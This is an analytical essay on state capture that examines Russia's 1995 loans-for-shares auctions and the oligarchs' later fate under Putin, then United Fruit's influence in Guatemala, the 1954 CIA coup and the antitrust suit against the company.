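By late 1995 the four-year-old Russian state badly needed cash. The political scientist Daniel Treisman reports in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) that it had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from selling state companies that year but had raised only $36 million by September. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, had banned the sale of shares in oil companies. Without new money, the government risked losing control of inflation again. The courts and police could not reliably protect property, and gangsters were selling the output of the main producing unit of the oil company Yukos. A presidential election was due in June 1996, and many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to beat President Boris Yeltsin.

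### How a loan became a sale

The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way round the Duma's ban, which became known as loans for shares. It worked as follows:

1. The government auctioned the right to lend it money. The winner made the loan and received a block of shares in a state company to manage in trust.
2. The government had until September 1996 to repay the loan and take back the shares.
3. If it did not repay, the lender could sell the shares at a second auction, which the lender organised.
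4. The lender recovered its loan from the proceeds and kept 30 per cent of any profit. The rest went to the government.

Soon after the scheme began, Euromoney's *The communist spectre* reported that nobody in Russia expected the government to repay the loans. It never did, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

The 30 per cent commission gave lenders a reason to seek a high price only when they sold the shares to someone else. A lender that bought the shares itself paid the whole of any increase and got back 30 per cent of it, so each extra dollar cost it 70 cents. For Yukos, the state received a loan of $159 million against 45 per cent of the shares, and less than $1 million more when the lender sold them.

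The auction for a loan against 40 per cent of Surgutneftegaz, the country's fifth-largest oil company, took place on 3 November 1995 in the remote Siberian town of Surgut, where the airport closed that day. Two bidders reached the auction room, and the organisers barred a third because of problems with its paperwork. Surgutneftegaz's own pension fund won. It lent $88.3 million and later kept the shares for the same amount. It also had to pay $227 million of the company's tax arrears within ten days. An outside bidder would have had to find that money for a company it did not yet control, so the condition favoured the existing managers.

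Potanin's plan originally covered 43 companies, but the managers of most of them arranged to have their firms left out. Of the 16 that remained, 12 attracted bids, and the loans totalled about $800 million.

### The case for capture

Several of the auctions resembled the one in Surgut. The winners were often front companies for the auctioneers, and they bid only slightly above the starting price. Auctioneers disqualified rivals on grounds that might have applied equally to the winner. More than once, a disqualified investor tore open his envelope to show a bid tens or hundreds of millions of dollars higher. Treisman notes that some of these bidders may not have had the cash, but he agrees that the scheme's execution appeared corrupt.

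The timetable gave the bankers a financial interest in Yeltsin's re-election. They made their loans before the election but could sell the shares only after it, and a Communist government would probably have cancelled the deals. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister who criticised the auctions, thought that Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme. Berezovsky had partial control of ORT, the largest television channel, and Vladimir Gusinsky owned another, NTV. Both men backed Yeltsin, who won in July 1996.

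The bankers also helped pay for the campaign, though the journalist David Hoffman reported that they profited from it overall through special deals in cheap government bonds. In April 1996, after the prime minister and the head of the privatisation agency had publicly discussed repaying the loans, leading businessmen met Zyuganov to talk about cooperation. They had good reason to frighten the Kremlin, but it is unclear whether they meant to.

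After the election, Potanin spent about six months as deputy prime minister, and Berezovsky about a year as deputy secretary of the Security Council, which advises the president. The government could have repaid about $800 million and resold the shares for more, since some had risen sharply after Yeltsin won. Instead it let the deadline pass, and the bankers kept the shares. Treisman guesses that officials were preoccupied with Yeltsin's heart surgery and did not want to fight the bankers while he was ill.

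A later lawsuit shows how valuable political access was. Berezovsky sued his former associate Roman Abramovich in London, claiming to have owned part of the oil company Sibneft. In *Berezovsky v Abramovich*, the judge, Elizabeth Gloster (2012), found that they had no such ownership agreement and that Abramovich had instead paid Berezovsky for political protection, an arrangement Russians call a *krysha*, or roof. They negotiated the amount each year, and some of the money went towards Berezovsky's expenses at the television channel ORT. Profits from a privatised company thus helped support a channel that gave Berezovsky political influence, which he sold back to the company's owner. In 2001 Abramovich ended the arrangement with a final payment of $1.3 billion to Berezovsky and his partner. Gloster relied heavily on Abramovich's testimony, which she found much more truthful than Berezovsky's,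 and she doubted that the court had seen the full picture of their dealings.

There is no evidence that anyone bribed an official to approve loans for shares. No concrete allegation emerged even when Gusinsky and Berezovsky fell out with the privatisation officials in 1997, although Gusinsky had won nothing from the scheme and so could have exposed a bribe without incriminating himself. The case therefore fits the wide definition of state capture better than the original one, which requires a private payment to an official.

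### What the shares were worth

Treisman compared what the state received with the market price of the same shares in October 1995, shortly before the auctions began, and in August and September 1996, when the loans fell due. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Stake | Who acquired it | Market value, October 1995 | State received | Discount at 1995 prices | Discount at 1996 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
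| Norilsk Nickel, 38% | Potanin | 263.6 | 230.2 | 13% | 28% |
| Sibneft, 51% | Berezovsky | 128.1 | 107.3 | 16% | 53% |
| Yukos, 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 290.5 | 159.8 | 45% | 46% |
| Surgutneftegaz, 40% | Its managers | 288.3 | 88.3 | 69% | 89% |
| LUKoil, 5% | Its managers | 383.0 | 41.0 | 89% | 88% |

At 1995 prices, the three oligarchs together paid $185 million less than market value, and the managers of the other two companies paid $542 million less. Russians called such managers "red directors" because they had run their factories and oilfields since Soviet times. The whole scheme was also smaller than its reputation suggests. The shares in all 12 companies were worth between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion, or 8 to 10 per cent of the stock market, and the companies' combined revenues were less than 9 per cent of GDP. Treisman estimates that the main industrial holdings of Berezovsky's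 seven bankers had revenues equal to about 6 per cent of GDP. Including profits moved to trading companies might raise this to 15 per cent, still far below half.

Some discount is normal when a government sells a large block of shares. The average in studies of other countries' privatisations is about 34 per cent. Russian buyers also took unusual risks, because the companies had huge debts and the Communists might return to power. According to an associate of Berezovsky, the investor George Soros refused to help Berezovsky bid for Sibneft and called the stake worthless. In 1997 the government had to postpone or cancel auctions of shares in five oil companies for lack of bids.

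These comparisons weaken the claim that the oligarchs paid almost nothing, but they do not show that the state got a fair price. The market prices came from trades in small blocks of shares. Buyers usually pay more per share for a stake of 45 or 51 per cent, which gives them control or close to it, so the discounts for Yukos and Sibneft were probably larger than the table suggests. Risk cannot fully explain the low prices, because an auctioneer needs to exclude rivals only if they might bid more. The rejected bids are probably better evidence of what the state lost, at least where the bidder had the money.

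The Surgutneftegaz figure may be too high. Treisman leaves out the tax arrears, which would raise the pension fund's outlay to about $315 million, more than the shares were worth. Leaving them out is reasonable if the company would have had to pay them anyway. Even without Surgutneftegaz, LUKoil's managers received a discount of $342 million, nearly twice what the three oligarchs received together.

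### How the companies performed

For about three years the new owners did all they could to squeeze out minority shareholders, for instance by issuing new shares to dilute their stakes. The companies then did very well. Between 1996 and 2001, reported pre-tax profits rose 36-fold at Yukos, tenfold at Sibneft and fivefold at Norilsk Nickel, although the oil price rose only from $21 to $24 a barrel. Between 1999 and 2003, output grew by 62 per cent at the oil companies that oligarchs had acquired through the scheme, 46 per cent at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, and 15 per cent at three state-owned oil companies. Treisman found that Yukos and Sibneft more than doubled their investment in oil production between 1998 and 2003, although critics had predicted that the oligarchs would strip these firms of their assets.

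*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky 2005) covers a much larger group of firms. Compared with firms that had other private Russian owners, productivity in 2002 grew about 8 percentage points faster in oligarchs' firms and 11 points faster in foreign-owned firms, with adjustments for industry, region and changes in labour and capital. Oligarchs' firms had no significant advantage in earlier years. The oligarchs may have bought firms with better prospects, and political connections could also explain some of the difference.

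The results after the sales count against the idea that the oligarchs had to ruin the companies to profit from them. But good management does not make a rigged sale honest, and an open auction might have found an equally capable owner.

Guriev and Rachinsky traced who owned about 1,700 large firms in the summer of 2003. They found that 22 oligarchic business groups controlled 42 per cent of the sample's employment and 39 per cent of its sales. The groups also had 39 per cent of sales across 32 industrial sectors that produced about three-quarters of Russia's industrial output. Their share of sales was 72 per cent in oil and 80 per cent in aluminium, but only 1 per cent in natural gas, where the state-controlled company Gazprom dominated. These figures are somewhat conservative, because a group that owned 60 per cent of a firm was counted as controlling only 60 per cent of its sales.

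Most of the 22 groups won nothing in loans for shares. Some of their owners had tried to bid but were shut out. Others had bought companies in earlier privatisations or had run them since Soviet times. The scheme made a few people extremely rich, but it cannot explain why ownership became so concentrated across Russian industry.

### Captors who were already inside

The capture thesis is strongest on the sale of public property, which private lenders took over and used to favour themselves. The evidence shows how they did this and who gained, so it meets the standard Carpenter and Moss proposed. It is harder to show that the oligarchs ran the government as a whole. Treisman knows of no decision they influenced while in office that the president or prime minister was not already inclined to make, and he says they lost almost all their main fights in those years.

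The red directors had more influence on economic policy. Their lobbying kept domestic oil and gas prices low for years, so anyone who could buy at those prices and sell abroad made huge profits. Oleg Soskovets, a former Soviet minister of metallurgy who became first deputy prime minister, obtained tax exemptions for the metals industry that the economist Anders Åslund estimated were worth about 2 per cent of GDP. That would be several times the combined discounts on the five stakes in the table. Vladimir Kadannikov, the head of the country's largest carmaker, also served as first deputy prime minister while the government was protecting the car industry from imports.

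At Gazprom, chief executive Rem Vyakhirev arranged that only a unanimous vote of the board, on which he sat, could remove him, so he could keep his job without bribing anyone. Under the original definition, most of this would count as influence rather than capture, because it came from long-standing ties. But its effect on the public may have been worse than that of capture. The 1999 business survey and the study *Laws for Sale* both found favours well beyond the Moscow banks. The bankers probably attracted more attention because their auctions were public and they boasted about their power.

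### The quarrel over Svyazinvest

The oligarchs' power was greatest when they wanted the same thing. They agreed about keeping the Communists out in 1996, but in 1997 Potanin and Gusinsky both wanted the stake that the government was selling in Svyazinvest, a telecommunications holding company, and Potanin won it. According to Treisman, the sale angered Gusinsky and his ally Berezovsky because it was honest, with a very high price and no rigging of the bidding in Gusinsky's favour.

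The economist Konstantin Sonin (2002) explains in *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* that each group at first mostly kept to its own part of the economy, and that the groups came into conflict as they expanded into unrelated businesses. In the fight over Svyazinvest, the two sides used newspapers, television news and officials as senior as the prime minister. Gusinsky's and Berezovsky's media revealed that five members of the privatisation team had received advances of $90,000 for chapters in a book, and alleged that these were disguised payments connected with the sale. The advances were legal, but Yeltsin dismissed several of the officials involved.

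The episode fits the models in which threats replace bribes, because the owner of a television channel could end an official's career without paying him anything. But the campaign did not get Gusinsky the company. He could not make the government reverse its decision, partly because another oligarch wanted it to stand.

### Exile and prison

In 1999 Yeltsin chose Vladimir Putin, a former intelligence officer, as his successor, and Berezovsky's channel attacked Putin's rivals. Putin became president in 2000. That July he told leading businessmen not to "blame the mirror", as Hellman and Kaufmann quote him, because they had largely formed the state themselves through political structures they controlled. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, he offered them an unwritten bargain in which he would leave their property alone if they paid taxes and did not use their political power against him.

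Gusinsky's television channel, NTV, had criticised Putin and the war in Chechnya. Police arrested Gusinsky in June 2000, and officials offered to drop the charges if he sold his media company to Gazprom. He signed an agreement to sell and left Russia. He then disowned the agreement, but Gazprom took over NTV in 2001. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the authorities had used his detention to bargain over the company.

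Berezovsky quarrelled publicly with Putin and fled in October 2000. He later gave up his 49 per cent of ORT for $170 million, according to a column in The Moscow Times (2012). Berezovsky said that Putin and his chief of staff had threatened him with prison unless he surrendered the shares, but the English court found this unproven. His case is therefore weaker evidence of direct coercion than Gusinsky's, though he faced arrest if he returned to Russia.

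Khodorkovsky stayed in Russia, and by 2003 he was the richest of the oligarchs. He openly criticised corruption in Putin's administration and financed opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, and he spent ten years in prison. The authorities gave Yukos enormous tax bills and broke it up, and the state oil company Rosneft took over its main producing unit. His wealth did not protect him. Guriev and Rachinsky valued the stakes he and his partners held at $24.4 billion in spring 2004, before the worst of the losses.

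These cases were part of a wider change in how oligarchs lost their assets. *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* (Serguey Braguinsky, 2009) followed 296 leading businesspeople from 1995 to 2006 and found that 130 lost control of their assets against their will. The yearly rate of such losses was about the same under Yeltsin and Putin. Under Yeltsin, most of the losses came from fights among the oligarchs, and about one in five victims also suffered arrest, forced exile, violence or other severe treatment. Under Putin, the government initiated most of the takeovers, and more than half of the victims suffered such treatment.

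The danger grew most for two overlapping groups, Yeltsin's former allies and Jewish oligarchs. Using a statistical model of the same careers, Braguinsky estimated that the chance of losing their assets and then facing punishment rose from about 5 per cent under Yeltsin to 28 per cent under Putin for the allies, and from about 6 per cent to 41 per cent for Jewish oligarchs. It stayed at about 11 per cent for oligarchs who had not actively supported Yeltsin. The estimates are imprecise, but a neutral campaign against crime should not have singled out either group. Braguinsky did find that oligarchs who reported higher incomes to the tax authorities were safer. This could mean that the government was rewarding honest taxpayers, or that people who already felt threatened were hiding money abroad.

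### Who was using whom

The record partly supports two readings of the 1990s. One is that the oligarchs ran the Russian state until Putin took it back. The other is that rulers used the oligarchs throughout. On this view, Yeltsin needed their money and television channels, and Putin discarded those who would not obey him. Yeltsin's government had its own reasons for the share scheme, including a wish to replace the red directors before a new parliament could stop it. It might also have had the businessmen's support without giving them shares, since they feared communism and Gusinsky backed Yeltsin without receiving any. But a government fully in control of the bankers would have had little reason to let them keep the shares cheaply after the election.

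The most likely explanation is that the president and the oligarchs each had something the other needed, and that the balance between them changed. In 1996 Yeltsin was ill and short of both money and votes. In 2000 Putin was popular, and the public sided with him against the oligarchs. In a July 2003 poll cited by Guriev and Rachinsky, 88 per cent of respondents said that all large fortunes had been acquired illegally, and 77 per cent wanted at least a partial review of privatisation. Throughout both periods the president kept the power to appoint ministers, security chiefs and prosecutors. The oligarchs could influence how he used that power but never held it, so their capture of the state was partial and did not extend to the institutions that could arrest them.

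The oligarchs' wealth did not decline with their political power. Companies owned by the 22 oligarch groups made about two-fifths of the industrial sales that Guriev and Rachinsky measured in 2003, three years after Putin offered his bargain. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, the two economists concluded that the oligarchs still had economic power but no political influence.

### A stronger president, not stronger checks

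The history of Russia's Audit Chamber, which examines public spending, suggests that independent courts and auditors did not end the oligarchs' influence. If they had, they could also have restrained the officials who replaced the oligarchs. The chamber reviewed the privatisations of 1993 to 2003, and its head, Sergei Stepashin, tried to present the results to the Duma. In early 2005 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the Duma had postponed the hearing three times, and that on one occasion Stepashin had appeared but deputies had refused to let him speak. A finding of illegality is more useful to a ruler who can choose whom to use it against, and one Russian news agency called the unpublished report a "bomb" hanging over the oligarchs.

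Meanwhile, a new law gave the president the right to nominate the head of the Audit Chamber. Yuri Boldyrev, a former deputy who had helped write the original law, said that the change ended the chamber's independence and that the chamber had made sense only when it could publish what the president wanted to hide. According to The Moscow Times' *346 Reports Later, Stepashin Steps Down From Audit Chamber* (2013), the chamber had become "the president's watchdog" by the time Stepashin left, and he was complaining that little happened to officials whose serious violations it had uncovered.

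Guriev and Rachinsky expected officials to extract more money from the oligarchs once Khodorkovsky had fallen, and they describe some early signs. In 2003 the Kremlin renovated the Konstantinovsky Palace near St Petersburg for $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million. Oligarchs paid for the work with "voluntary" donations of $10 million each, and some complained anonymously that they could not refuse. The ruling party also raised $150 million from oligarchs that year. Officials were now using the threat of prosecution to take money from businessmen, a decade after businessmen had used officials to get hold of public property.

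### Why the oligarchs had not wanted better courts

The oligarchs had much to lose, yet they did little to build courts that could protect them. Many reformers had expected privatisation to create owners who would demand secure property rights. In 1998, before any of the three oligarchs fell, Sonin began work on an explanation of why this did not happen, which he published in a journal in 2003. He argued that the rich may gain more from weak property rights than they lose, because they can afford private protection and use it to take property from others.

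In his model, each family divides its wealth between present spending, productive capital (k) and private protection (h), such as guards, lawyers or corrupt ties with officials. The capital it ends up holding is proportional to

k × h^θ,

where θ is zero if the state protects property fully and rises as that protection weakens. Suppose that one family has wealth of 10, that ninety others have 1 each, and that all of them care equally about the present and the future. Under full protection nobody spends anything on h, and each family invests half its wealth. The rich family has 5 units of capital out of a total of 50.

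If θ is 1, each family does best by putting a third of its wealth into each use, so total capital falls to 33.3. Because the rich family spends ten times as much as a poor family on both capital and protection, its claim is a hundred times as large. It ends up with 17.5 units of capital, more than three times as much as before, while each poor family's capital falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

The rich family gains only if there are enough other people to take from. With ten poor families instead of ninety, it would end up with only 6.1 units, too little to make up for having less to spend now. Sonin therefore finds that rising inequality can eventually make the rich want somewhat better protection of property. Where they dominate politics, though, this improvement can stop well before property is secure for everyone. Sonin wrote elsewhere that the rich do not need independent courts or efficient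 bureaucrats.

The oligarchs' lobbying fits this argument fairly well. In 2000 they took over the main association of Russian industrialists, which then pressed for lower taxes and a competent judiciary, among other reforms. Guriev and Rachinsky found that the association was most successful on issues such as taxes, and did much less to promote banking reform or a strong competition authority, which would have helped new rivals. Potanin's group had called for the rule of law during the Svyazinvest fight, but it was defending a purchase it had just won. The oligarchs also had a reason to fear honest courts that Sonin's model leaves out, since such courts might have examined how they got their companies.

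The model also leaves out a ruler who commands his own police. Private guards and bribed officials may protect a rich man against a business rival, but they are much less useful against a president who can dismiss the officials and arrest the man. *Economic Transition and the Rise of Alternative Institutions*, a later paper by Sonin and Lamberova, includes such a ruler. It argues that a leader free of institutional limits appoints personal associates to key posts because more competent people are more likely to switch their support to a challenger.

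In the years before his arrest, Khodorkovsky tried to make Yukos safer by adopting international accounting standards, appointing independent directors and hiring foreign executives. These measures made the company a leader in transparency and reassured investors, but no Russian court stopped the state from breaking it up.

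## Guatemala: United Fruit in the archives

United Fruit was a Boston company that grew bananas in Central America and sold them mainly in the United States. Unlike the oligarchs the Russian president turned against, it had a stronger government to appeal to. It lost its privileges in Guatemala after a revolution in 1944, and ten years later the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) overthrew the elected government that had taken much of the company's land. People often combine two claims about this history that need different evidence: that the company captured the Guatemalan state before 1944, and that it captured United States policy in 1954.

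### Concessions from two dictators

Manuel Estrada Cabrera, who ruled Guatemala from 1898 to 1920, wanted a railway from the capital to Puerto Barrios on the Atlantic coast but did not have the money to finish it. In 1904 his government signed a contract with Minor Keith, one of United Fruit's founders. Keith agreed to finish the line in return for land, port facilities at Puerto Barrios, tax exemptions and the right to run the railway for 99 years.

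Jorge Ubico, dictator from 1931 to 1944, was just as generous. He gave United Fruit favourable terms for a huge plantation at Tiquisate, near the Pacific, and in 1936 released it from its promise to build a port on that coast. A modern Pacific port would have taken traffic from the railway, in which the company had a large stake.

In 1992 the CIA hired the historian Nick Cullather to write an internal account of the coup from its own files. *Secret History* (Cullather, 1999) reports that under Ubico, United Fruit bought controlling shares in the railway, the electricity supplier and the telegraph. The company employed as many as 40,000 people, and its executives could decide prices, taxes and the treatment of workers without government interference. Guatemalans called it *El Pulpo*, the Octopus.

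Control of transport allowed United Fruit to charge Guatemalans what amounted to a tax. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Fisher, 1953) records a complaint that Guillermo Toriello, Guatemala's ambassador in Washington, made to the State Department in March 1953. He said United Fruit paid $75 to send a railway car of bananas, while Guatemalans paid $575. Toriello was not a neutral source, and large customers usually get a discount, but a discount of 87 per cent is unusual. He said the government had to build a highway to the Atlantic to provide fair competition.

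The tax authorities did little to restrain United Fruit either. According to Cullather, the company valued its Tiquisate land at $19 million, but the land's taxable value was assessed at just over $1 million.

This was state capture in the broad sense of the term, since the company obtained public assets and exemptions at the public's expense. The capture was partial, because Ubico kept the army, the police and the power to appoint officials, and he could probably have withdrawn the favours. The company's hold on the state depended on him, but it controlled the railway and the port independently of him and kept them after he fell.

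### Losing the state

In June 1944 a soldier killed a young schoolteacher during protests against Ubico. A general strike followed, and Ubico handed power to his generals. Younger officers, including Captain Jacobo Arbenz, deposed the generals in October and allowed a free election, which a professor named Juan José Arévalo won.

Arévalo's labour code of 1947 gave industrial workers the right to organise and treated farms with 500 or more workers as industries. United Fruit said the code singled it out, and the American embassy agreed. Inside the State Department, Fishburn (1950), in *Memorandum by the Labor Officer of the Office of Regional American Affairs*, disputed this. The code required large farms to give ten days of paid holiday a year instead of five, and to pay time and a half for overtime instead of time and a quarter. United Fruit had 17,000 employees, and the next largest agricultural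 firms had between 500 and 1,000. No other American company in Guatemala complained of discrimination under the code.

Fishburn accepted United Fruit's complaint that Guatemalan officials had favoured the workers in a 1949 strike, but noted that a Guatemalan-owned cement company had met with similar hostility. He warned that siding with United Fruit would let communists pose as champions of labour and national sovereignty.

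United Fruit could no longer get its way by asking the president, as it had under Ubico, so it turned to economic pressure. In September 1951, after a storm had destroyed some of the banana plants at Tiquisate, it laid off 4,000 workers there and stopped their wages. The courts ordered the company to reinstate them, but a company vice-president ignored the order. He told Arbenz, who had become president that March, that United Fruit would halt operations unless the government guaranteed three years without wage increases and exempted the company from the labour code.

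### Paid at its own valuation

Arbenz's land reform, Decree 900 of June 1952, allowed the government to take idle land from large estates and give it to peasants in plots of 8 to 33 acres. The government paid owners the value they had declared for tax, in 25-year bonds with 3 per cent interest.

Time magazine reported that at Tiquisate the government planned to take about 125,000 acres of woodland and scrub, 87,000 acres that tenants used for grazing and farming, and 12,000 acres on which the company let its workers grow food. Land planted with bananas was exempt. United Fruit wanted the idle land because Panama disease, a fungus that attacks the roots, eventually ruins banana plantations and forces growers to move. The final area was 233,973 acres, and the government and the company disagreed widely about its value.

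| Valuation | Total | Per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemalan government's offer | $594,572 | $2.54 |
| Company's unofficial valuation | $11.5 million | $49 |
| Formal claim by the United States | $15,854,849 | $68 |

Time reported that Washington's claim on behalf of United Fruit was almost 27 times Guatemala's offer. To defend its price, the company had to explain why it had paid tax on so much less. Toriello said that he had lost land himself under the reform and thought the value declared for tax was a fair payment.

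The company had a case that the compensation was too low. A declared tax value is poor evidence of what land is worth, even if the owner understated it. The bonds were also worth less than their face value. An investor who required a 6 per cent return would have paid only about 62 cents on the dollar, and might have wanted a higher return from a government in conflict with its landowners. President Dwight Eisenhower called the compensation "woefully inadequate" in his memoir, *Mandate for Change*, though he also wrote that expropriation did not in itself prove communism.

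Independent rulings were also hard to get. In February 1953, after landowners sued, Guatemala's Supreme Court declared the reform unconstitutional and ordered a halt to expropriations. Arbenz dismissed the judges, and Congress upheld his decision after 39 hours of debate. This removed a check on the president, even if the reform itself may have been just. In August the government ordered another 174,000 acres expropriated, this time on the Atlantic side, according to an embassy telegram to the State Department.

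### Friends in Washington

By then United Fruit had been lobbying the American government for several years. It hired Thomas Corcoran, a well-connected Washington lawyer, who told the company that its problem was political. In May 1950 Corcoran met Thomas Mann, who ran the State Department's office for Central America, to discuss how to get a centrist elected president of Guatemala. Mann thought no special action was needed. Corcoran also met Allen Dulles, who later became director of the CIA, but Cullather found that the agency showed little interest without the State Department's approval.

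Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, ran a campaign for United Fruit to influence public opinion. It sent correspondents from *Time*, *Newsweek*, the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* to report on communism in Guatemala. The company's publicity director told audiences that whenever they read "United Fruit" in communist propaganda, they could substitute "United States". This influence was legal and familiar, and its effect is hard to measure because American newspapers in the early 1950s were already inclined to look for communists.

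The company also gave money and arms to Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled Guatemalan officer who was planning a revolt. In 1952 Anastasio Somoza, the dictator of Nicaragua, told American officials that he and Castillo Armas would overthrow Arbenz if Washington supplied weapons. The CIA approved a plan, called PBFORTUNE, on 18 August and halted it on 8 October. Historians generally credit Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who had no stake in the company, with persuading President Truman to stop it, even though the company's preferred rebel was about to receive American arms.

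### The operation of 1954

Eisenhower took office in January 1953, with John Foster Dulles as secretary of state and his brother Allen as director of the CIA. The agency approved a new plan, PBSUCCESS, that December. The operation slightly exceeded its budget of about $3 million.

Castillo Armas entered Guatemala from Honduras on 18 June 1954 with a few hundred men. They were too weak to defeat the Guatemalan army, but the CIA added aircraft, propaganda broadcasts and the implied threat of an American invasion. The army's commanders would not fight, and Arbenz resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas became president after a series of short-lived juntas and returned United Fruit's land.

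United Fruit had failed to regain control of Guatemala's presidency, congress or labour courts. Its opponents lost power anyway, because the CIA needed only one Guatemalan institution, the army, to give way. Secrecy also meant that very few Americans had to agree to the operation, and that courts and newspapers could not review it.

Officials tried not to draw attention to the company. According to a CIA *Briefing Paper* that the State Department later published, the agency dealt with Castillo Armas in the name of a fictitious group of anti-communist businessmen, "not United Fruit". In a telegram reproduced by the College of Wooster, John Peurifoy, the ambassador in Guatemala, advised Washington to play down the fruit company and concentrate on communism. His advice could have been meant to hide that protecting the company was the real motive, but officials who cared mainly about communism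 would also have wanted to keep an unpopular company out of the argument.

### Did the Dulles brothers own shares?

Many accounts say the Dulles brothers had money in United Fruit. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) says both owned stock. UMBC's *Topic Background*, written for schools, refers to their "financial ties" to the company. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, by the economists Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), says Allen Dulles had sat on United Fruit's board, but gives no source.

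The claim may be true but is unproven, because nobody seems to have produced a share register, brokerage statement or board minutes that would settle it. The evidence for a professional connection is better. John Foster Dulles had been a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm that had worked for the company's railway subsidiary.

Other officials had clearer links to United Fruit. John Moors Cabot, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America in 1953, was the brother of Thomas Cabot, a former head of the company. Thomas had also worked at the State Department, though he left before planning for PBSUCCESS began. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, had run a Boston bank connected with the company. In June 1954 he asked to be excused when the National Security Council discussed United Fruit.

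Such ties made it easy for the company to get a hearing, but they do not show that the officials decided differently because of them. In the meeting Fisher recorded, Cabot told Toriello that the expropriation was a "subsidiary" problem that the two governments could settle once they had dealt with communism. Cabot might have said this for show, since he was talking to a foreign ambassador.

### Share prices after secret decisions

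Dube and colleagues tested whether investors learnt of the CIA's plans in advance. They looked for coups in which the CIA tried to change the regime, the planning documents had since been made public, and the government had expropriated a company with traded shares. Five cases qualified, in Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. From the documents they listed 22 secret events, of which 21 were decisions to approve, fund or cancel an operation and one was the killing of the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba.

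For each company, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return expected from the market's movements. If the expected return was 0.5 per cent and the shares rose by 2.5 per cent, the abnormal return would be 2 per cent. They then scaled the results by exposure, which is the value of the expropriated assets divided by the company's earlier market value, so that they could compare companies with small and large losses.

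On average, an authorisation raised the shares of a hypothetical company that had lost everything by 9.4 per cent over four days and 13.4 per cent over sixteen. For Guatemala, the four-day rise was 16.5 per cent. United Fruit's exposure was about 14.8 per cent, so its shares rose by about 2.4 per cent more than expected. With the company valued at $531 million, each authorisation added about $13 million, not far below the whole American claim for Tiquisate.

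The scaled figure of 16.5 per cent for a fully expropriated company depends on an estimate that United Fruit lost $78.3 million in assets, nearly five times that claim. The later seizures explain some of the difference, but the estimate may be too high. If so, the effect would be larger than 16.5 per cent. The 2.4 per cent would not change, because it comes directly from the share price.

Only four of the events concerned Guatemala: the approval and cancellation of PBFORTUNE, and two approvals of PBSUCCESS. With so few events, the results could well be luck, so Dube and colleagues compared the four-day returns with those of an ordinary period, counting a fall after the cancellation as a success. Three of the four ranked in the top tenth, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

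The researchers' other checks support the result. Shares of similar companies did not react to the authorisations, and shares of the expropriated companies did not react when the researchers shifted the dates by 5 to 40 days. The effect remained when they excluded dates on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader. They found little effect in Chile and none in Cuba, where the plans had leaked so widely that a secret approval gave investors little new information.

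The most likely explanation is that someone with secret information traded on it or talked to people who did. Dube and colleagues could not identify the traders, who might have been company insiders or officials' friends on Wall Street with no connection to United Fruit.

The study shows that the coup was valuable to the company and that some investors expected it to be, but not that the company caused it. United Fruit's shares would also have risen if Eisenhower had acted only out of fear of communism, since investors knew that a new government would probably return the land. Dube and colleagues say they cannot tell whether economic motives were decisive. Carpenter and Moss likewise object to inferring regulatory capture from who benefits.

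### The government sues United Fruit

While the CIA was planning a coup that would help United Fruit, the Justice Department was preparing to break the company up. *Report Prepared by the National Security Council Planning Board* (1953) summarises the department's charges that United Fruit fixed prices, divided up markets, sold at low prices to injure competitors, and reserved shipping space it did not need to keep rivals from using it. The Planning Board advised against a lawsuit "regardless of the merits", because calling the company a lawbreaker would appear to prove Arbenz right. The Justice Department held off suing for a year.

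Cullather takes the delay as a sign that Washington was using the company against communism rather than being used by it. He dates the State Department's intervention to 1951, under Truman, but the memorandum he cites is from May 1953. Whichever date is right, United Fruit gained time more because of Guatemala than because of its own merits.

The National Security Council again discussed suing United Fruit on 17 June 1954, the day before Castillo Armas crossed the border. According to the minutes, which the College of Wooster reproduces, John Foster Dulles saw no reason to delay. He thought a lawsuit might even help American policy, because many Central Americans believed that Washington's only aim was to protect the company. Eisenhower favoured suing if the company had broken the law. Allen Dulles worried that an announcement in the next few days might support Arbenz's position, but expected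 the problem to pass within a month.

The Justice Department sued United Fruit on 2 July, five days after Arbenz resigned. Time said the case might destroy the "legend" that American policy served United Fruit's dividends. Some officials plainly hoped it would, but the lawsuit was more than a gesture. Twenty months later, according to Time's *On with the Trial*, the head of the antitrust division told Congress that the two sides had still not settled.

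United Fruit and the Justice Department settled the lawsuit on 4 February 1958, without a trial or any admission of guilt, according to a later Justice Department filing. Time reported that United Fruit, which then had 60 per cent of the American banana market, agreed to create a competitor with enough property to import about nine million stems. A company that controlled the whole American government would not have had to do this. United Fruit might still have captured part of the government, since the CIA and the Justice Department had different aims, but the president and the secretary of state had backed both the coup and the lawsuit.

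### Bananas or communism

The best-known case against United Fruit is Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer's *Bitter Fruit* (1982), which argued that the company played a decisive part in persuading Eisenhower's administration to remove Arbenz, and drew attention to the company's lobbyists and ties to officials. Richard Immerman's *The CIA in Guatemala* (1982) put more weight on the Cold War outlook that led officials to mistake nationalist reform for communism. Piero Gleijeses's *Shattered Hope* (1991) found that Arbenz really was close to the Guatemalan communists, and quoted one of their leaders, José Manuel Fortuny, as saying, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas."

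The communists were a small party, with four of the 61 seats in congress and no cabinet ministers. But Fortuny was a friend of the president, and he and two colleagues drafted the land reform. American officials recognized the communists' influence but wrongly assumed that Moscow directed it. Gleijeses found only one Soviet approach to Arbenz's government, an attempt to buy bananas, which failed because the Guatemalans could not arrange transport without United Fruit.

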